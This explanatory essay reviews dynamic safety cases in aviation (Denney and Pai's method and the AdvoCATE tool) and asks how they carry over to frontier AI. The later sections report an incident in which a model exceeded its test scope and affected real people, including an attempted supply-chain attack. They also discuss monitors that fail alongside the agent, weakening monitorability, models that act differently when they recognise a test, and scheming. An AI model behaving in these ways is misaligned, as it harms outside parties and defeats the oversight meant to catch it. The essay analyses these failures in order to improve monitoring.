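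On the same assumption, most of the published increase comes from the revised probability of obscured markings. That revision alone would raise the risk by about 31%, while relaxing the barrier alone would raise it by about 13%. Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift, which comes from changes inside the system, from drift in its environment. An operator who saw only the ratio of 1.49 might tighten the barrier when the larger problem was obscured runway markings.

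The update also combines 32 tests of the original barrier with ten operations of the relaxed one. The model assumes a fixed probability of success, so the old results pull the estimate towards 0.75, even though the barrier succeeded in only 60% of the new operations by Denney and Pai's count. This is a serious weakness in a method for detecting change. An engineer could give older data less weight, but would have to choose the weighting.

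The baseline of 1.6 per 100,000 also exceeds the illustrative target of one overrun per million operations, by a factor of 16. Denney and Pai suggest that if a tenth of operations take place in these conditions, the corresponding indicator could be one overrun per 100,000. The baseline exceeds that too, and the indicator would allow as many overruns in that tenth as the target allows in all operations. Denney and Pai assume that category 4D meets the target and treat the move to 4C as the breach.

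The final ratio, which the paper gives as about 10, contains a smaller error. It is calculated from the last two columns of the table, but the definition requires a comparison with the approved baseline, which gives a ratio of 15.

The example is therefore not evidence that the method gives the right warning at the right time, but the basic idea of tracing barrier failures through to accident risk is unaffected.

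### Is relative risk more credible?

Denney and Pai say their examples are only illustrative and cover one operating scenario. A figure for the whole system would have to combine all the scenarios, a step they leave for later. They also warn that the binomial model may stop being appropriate as more data arrive.

Denney and Pai's prototype passes only the mean of each distribution through the safety architecture. This leaves out considerable uncertainty, since the standard deviation of the updated barrier integrity is about 0.07, while the update moved the estimate by less than 0.04. A ratio of 1.49 given without a range looks more certain than it is. They plan to carry the uncertainty through to the final risk.

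They also accept that people may reasonably doubt numerical estimates for very rare events, but reply that relative measures such as the risk ratio partly avoid the problem.

This is partly right. If the engineers misjudged emergency braking by a factor of five but the braking has not changed since, the error affects both the old and new estimates and cancels out. Errors in only one estimate do not cancel, and neither does a wrong assumption about which barriers fail together. The ratio also cannot show that the original risk was acceptable, so it is better suited to detecting deterioration than to justifying the initial approval.

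### Keeping the indicators and the argument consistent

When engineers add or replace indicators, they also have to update the argument. Denney and Pai propose a formal test of whether the argument and indicators still match. The argument should trace the safety architecture backwards from each accident to its causes. Each step contains the claim that the risk is acceptable because the barriers work and the causes are as likely as stated. Every one of these claims about a barrier or a probability should have an indicator.

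The test converts between the argument and the indicators in both directions. If engineers build a skeleton argument from the indicators and then extract the indicators from that skeleton, they should get the same set back. If they instead extract indicators from the full argument and build a skeleton from those, the full argument may contain more reasoning than the skeleton but must not conflict with it.

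This would catch an indicator that no longer supports any claim, but not a badly chosen threshold or a claim that leaves out an important cause. Denney and Pai also exclude changes to the safety architecture, such as replacing a barrier, which is a likely response to a bad result.

### Other ways to update confidence

Other researchers have worked on the same problem. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines dynamic and modular safety cases for systems that reconfigure themselves while running. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) depart from Bayesian updating because they want confidence to fall as soon as a violation occurs.

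Their method gives each claim three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r good observations and s bad ones, these are

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. During operation, a monitor checks each frame for a violation, which occurs when the network misses more than a threshold share of the nearby cones. Belief rises while there are no violations. After a violation, the method moves belief directly to disbelief without increasing uncertainty.

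If Denney and Pai's method were given the cone test results and then four failures in ten, the estimated success rate would fall only from 95.7% to 95.5%. The more testing engineers do before deployment, the more slowly the estimate responds afterwards. Herd and Heinemann's method avoids this, but its result is a degree of confidence in a claim, which engineers cannot compare with a target of one overrun per million operations. They also tested it in a simulator that supplied the true position of every cone, which a car on a real road would not have.

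Diemert (2026) is more sceptical of numbers in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Victoria. A confidence of 0.96 expresses an expert's degree of belief, but people tend to read it as meaning that the system will fail four times in 100. They may also trust a figure more because it has many decimal places. Diemert's alternative, Certus, expresses confidence in phrases such as "very high belief" and combines them using a small formal language. An engineer can make belief in a claim depend on an indicator's current value, and can include reasons for doubting the claim. Diemert evaluated Certus with several analyses and a case study.

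The complaint about misreading applies less to Denney and Pai, because their figures are meant to estimate how often things happen. The complaint about precision does apply, since they give the baseline as 1.5998 in 100,000 when one of its inputs comes from 32 tests. Diemert also asks how to choose the level of confidence at which to act. Denney and Pai have the same problem with the risk ratio and leave the choice of thresholds to future work.

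Failures can also be hard to count by scenario because, as *CUBICS* (2026) points out, it may be uncertain whether a system is in a given context, such as rain or darkness. In the taxiing example, someone has to decide whether each operation took place at dusk with low visibility, and a different decision would change the count.

Some reasons to revise a safety case do not appear in failure counts. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), on automated vehicles, describes field data as the main source of improvements but also lists new laws, standards and safety mechanisms as triggers for revision.

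### What exists and what is still a proposal

As of the 2024 paper, AdvoCATE could import data from simulations or sensors as it arrived, calculate metrics over many runs, and trace each indicator to the relevant parts of the safety case. A table showed indicators in green or red, and a dashboard ranked hazards by risk and barriers by integrity. Denney and Pai call this implementation preliminary.

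People still have to make the harder decisions. Denney and Pai want a framework for establishing how risk has changed, which safety measures operators could legitimately relax, and what to change in the system and its safety case. The 2024 paper deals mainly with how risk has changed. It leaves a full method for setting targets, choosing indicators, and making the resulting changes to later work. Any practical version would also have to fit airlines' and airports' own safety management systems.

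In related work at Ames, *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking the assurance case to the ground control software that people use to monitor remote vehicles. Brat (2025), in *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, lists the AdvoCATE dashboard and its extension to operations among the centre's accomplishments. Brat also names Boeing, the FAA and DARPA in a table of the tool's impact, but does not describe any of them using a dynamic case on a system in service.

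Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce". They use existing safety standards to find suitable indicators for functions such as limiting force and speed in robots that work alongside people. These robots may be an easier place to start than aircraft, because the standards already give engineers something specific to measure. Buysse and colleagues also propose adding a digital twin, a computer model of the robot, to reduce the uncertainty in the safety case.

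## What this work offers safety cases for advanced AI

Denney's published work is about aviation, and Denney does not appear to have taken a public position on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Others have connected this work to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects to turning safety cases into fixed standards, and in doing so cites the 2015 paper on dynamic safety cases that Habli wrote with Denney and Pai. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2011 confidence method in a footnote on modelling uncertainty. Neither paper applies the risk calculations from the taxiing example to a frontier model, so any claim about how well they would carry over is an inference.

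### What a frontier AI safety case claims

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a chatbot-style model that anyone with a free account can use. The developer claims that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. Experts decide which capabilities would be dangerous, and tests show that the model does not have them. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and software tools, and for some further training. Beyond those limits, the developer has to write a new case.

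This is called an inability argument, and Buhl and colleagues expected it to stop working as models improved. Developers would then have to argue that safeguards contain the model, that the model can be trusted, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. In 2024, developers had no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made them a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published templates and sketches. A related document, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, has a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The evaluation organisation METR published an outside review of that section in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*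 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The FAA was in a much stronger position than METR, because the drones could not fly until it approved the safety case.

### The argument for borrowing more

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not most of the method. They mainly object that safety cases for frontier AI start too late. The developer trains a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found no sufficiently serious problems. Aircraft engineers also test, but an aircraft is safe to fly largely because of decisions they made while designing it. Feakins and colleagues want the case to start before training, cover choices such as filtering dangerous material out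 of the training data, and continue until the developer retires the model.

Feakins and colleagues draw an example argument in GSN. Its top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it covers two hazardous events. One is output that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. Each has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The results are placeholders, such as an "X%" decrease in harmful output, so the example shows how to organise the argument but not whether a developer could complete it. For later work, they point to broader frameworks, including the BIG Argument, which Habli and others proposed in 2025 for AI safety cases.

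Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he objects that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His objection about reasoning is close to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is exactly what a safety case is for. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because a dynamic safety case with current risk figures would look a lot like a regularly updated risk report, except that it would also have to argue that the risk is acceptable.

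Even Feakins and colleagues expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. Denney and Pai's calculations depend on four conditions that the taxiing aircraft roughly meets: a bounded operating context, failures that people can count, barriers with a known effect, and tests that resemble real use.

### A bounded operating context

Denney and Pai's worked example fixes the aircraft's speed, the light, the weather and the state of the runway. A frontier model released to the public has no such limits, and Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. They suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications. An agent that reconciles a company's accounts with a fixed set of tools would be much closer to the taxiing aircraft, because its operating conditions are also limited.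 NASA's software assurance guidance also applies to individual projects, and recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical applications unless there is, among other things, a documented AI safety case.

Specifying a limit for a capable agent does not ensure that the agent stays within it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice for such tests at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

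In a GSN diagram, "the agent works on a simulated network" would normally be context, which needs no evidence. If the agent can leave the network, the statement should be a claim, with barriers and evidence beneath it.

### Failures that people can count

The nine runs show that successes and failures can sometimes be counted. In the 2024 method's notation, 34 successes and 9 failures give Beta(34, 9), so the estimated probability of staying within scope is 0.79, with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

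What this number describes is less clear, because the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its general-release models. In bow tie terms, the number estimates how often the threat arises in one kind of task, but not the integrity of the missing barriers. It also counts all nine runs equally, although the incident included an attempted supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that other people rely on).

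Failure is easy to define for the taxiing aircraft, which must stay within 2 metres of the centerline. But Feakins and colleagues ask whether goal misspecification, in which developers give a model the wrong objective, becomes a hazardous event when the flaw exists, when deaths are foreseeable, or only when a superintelligent model is scheming. A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by counting something narrower, such as an agent's attempts to use a password nobody gave it. That count would be reliable, but the rest of the argument would have to connect it to catastrophe.

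Someone also has to notice the failure. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. This could hide an increase in risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors detect 90% of violations one year and 60% the next, while violations become one and a half times as common. The number of recorded violations would stay the same, so the risk ratio would be 1 despite the increase.

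### Barriers with a known effect

A common barrier for AI agents is a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning and can stop it. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Engineers therefore have little basis for assigning such a monitor an integrity of 0.9 or 0.99.

Multiplying the integrities of several barriers is even harder to justify, because the barriers may fail together. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's simulated replications of the test. In these, the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. Models from other companies gave similar results. A monitor built on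 a similar model might accept the same bad reasons. The agent's own restraint and the monitor would then fail together, like the two drone barriers that depended on one radar.

Deliberate action also differs from accidents, because a person trying to misuse a model will look for a request that gets through, whereas shadows fall on a runway regardless of which images the neural network handles worst. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 requests in 100. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse or share the request that worked. The integrity of 0.99 applied to the testers' requests and would no longer hold. A model pursuing a goal of its own could cause the same problem.

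Some safeguards have measured effects. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which training a model to reason about safety rules before acting reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A safety architecture could treat this training as a barrier with an integrity of at least 0.9, though that value is only as reliable as the tests behind it.

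### Tests that resemble real use

Asaadi and colleagues had to worry about whether their simulated images looked enough like a real runway, but not about whether the neural network would recognise the simulator and steer more carefully in it.

Frontier models do recognise tests, and Anthropic has tried to measure how often this affects what they do. It used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. The forum writer cheema (2026) quotes these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

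It is hard to guess whether tests understate or overstate the risk in real use. The obvious fear is that they understate it because a model behaves better when it thinks people are testing it. In the AISI incident, however, the model behaved harmfully towards real people while believing that its targets were simulated. That belief cannot fully explain the behaviour, because Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice is sensible, but it does not give engineers a factor for converting test results into a rate for real use.

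A long test record would also make Bayesian updating slow to correct the estimate, as with the traffic cones. If a model failed 10 of 10,000 tests and then 5 of its first 100 real tasks, the estimated failure rate would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.15%.

### Very rare and very large harms

To be 95% confident of meeting the one-in-ten-million threshold from the operating record alone, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Denney and Pai instead calculate the risk from more frequent barrier failures. Doing the same for a catastrophe that a model or a person brings about deliberately would require barrier figures and test results that developers do not yet have.

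Severity is also a problem. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model has any chance of causing human extinction, the severity and the risk both appear to be infinite. They suggest the British principle of making risk as low as reasonably practicable, which lets a developer stop adding precautions when their cost is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. This does not really solve the problem, because if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing its probability. The developer still has to put some limit on the severity or set a maximum probability directly. Denney and Pai's risk ratio avoids this problem only for later changes, because it compares one probability with another.

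### What developers could use now

The parts of Denney's work that need the fewest numbers transfer best to advanced AI. A developer can write down the assumptions behind a safety claim, attach a measurement to each, and decide in advance what result would prompt a review of the case. Buhl and colleagues already recommend much of this. In their example, a safety case relies on a model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate. They say the developer should track the actual rate after release and update the case when someone finds a new way around the safeguard.

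Denney and Pai also link every indicator to a particular claim or barrier and check that none is missing. For an AI agent, part of the result might look like this. The first two rows adapt examples from Buhl and colleagues, and the other two apply the same idea to the failures in the AISI test.

| Claim | What to measure | What reopens the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests at the stated rate | Refusals in a sample that people have checked | A lower rate, or a new way around the safeguard |
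| The model's capabilities remain within the allowance | Capability test scores and the amount of further training | Improvement beyond the allowance |
| The agent stays within its permissions | Attempts to reach other systems | Any attempt |
| The monitor catches violations | Planted violations that it misses | More misses than the case assumes |

The last row matters most because the third row depends on it. Planting violations is like checking a radar against known traffic, and it would reveal a decline in monitoring that would not show up in the count of recorded violations. It would probably work better for ordinary mistakes than for deliberate concealment, since people can only plant examples they have thought of.

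The numerical method is also most likely to work for ordinary mistakes. If an agent in a narrow job sometimes deletes the wrong file, the failures are frequent enough to count, and no one is deliberately trying to defeat the backups. A developer could estimate how often the backups fail and update that estimate much as Denney and Pai do for a taxiing aircraft. AdvoCATE, the software for keeping the records, already exists, and NASA's *TC4 ARC Accomplishments* lists it as open source, with Denney as the contact.

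Developers would still need a procedure for changing the barriers. For example, AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, which is a change to the safety architecture. Denney and Pai's consistency check does not cover such changes, and they are likely to be frequent for frontier AI.
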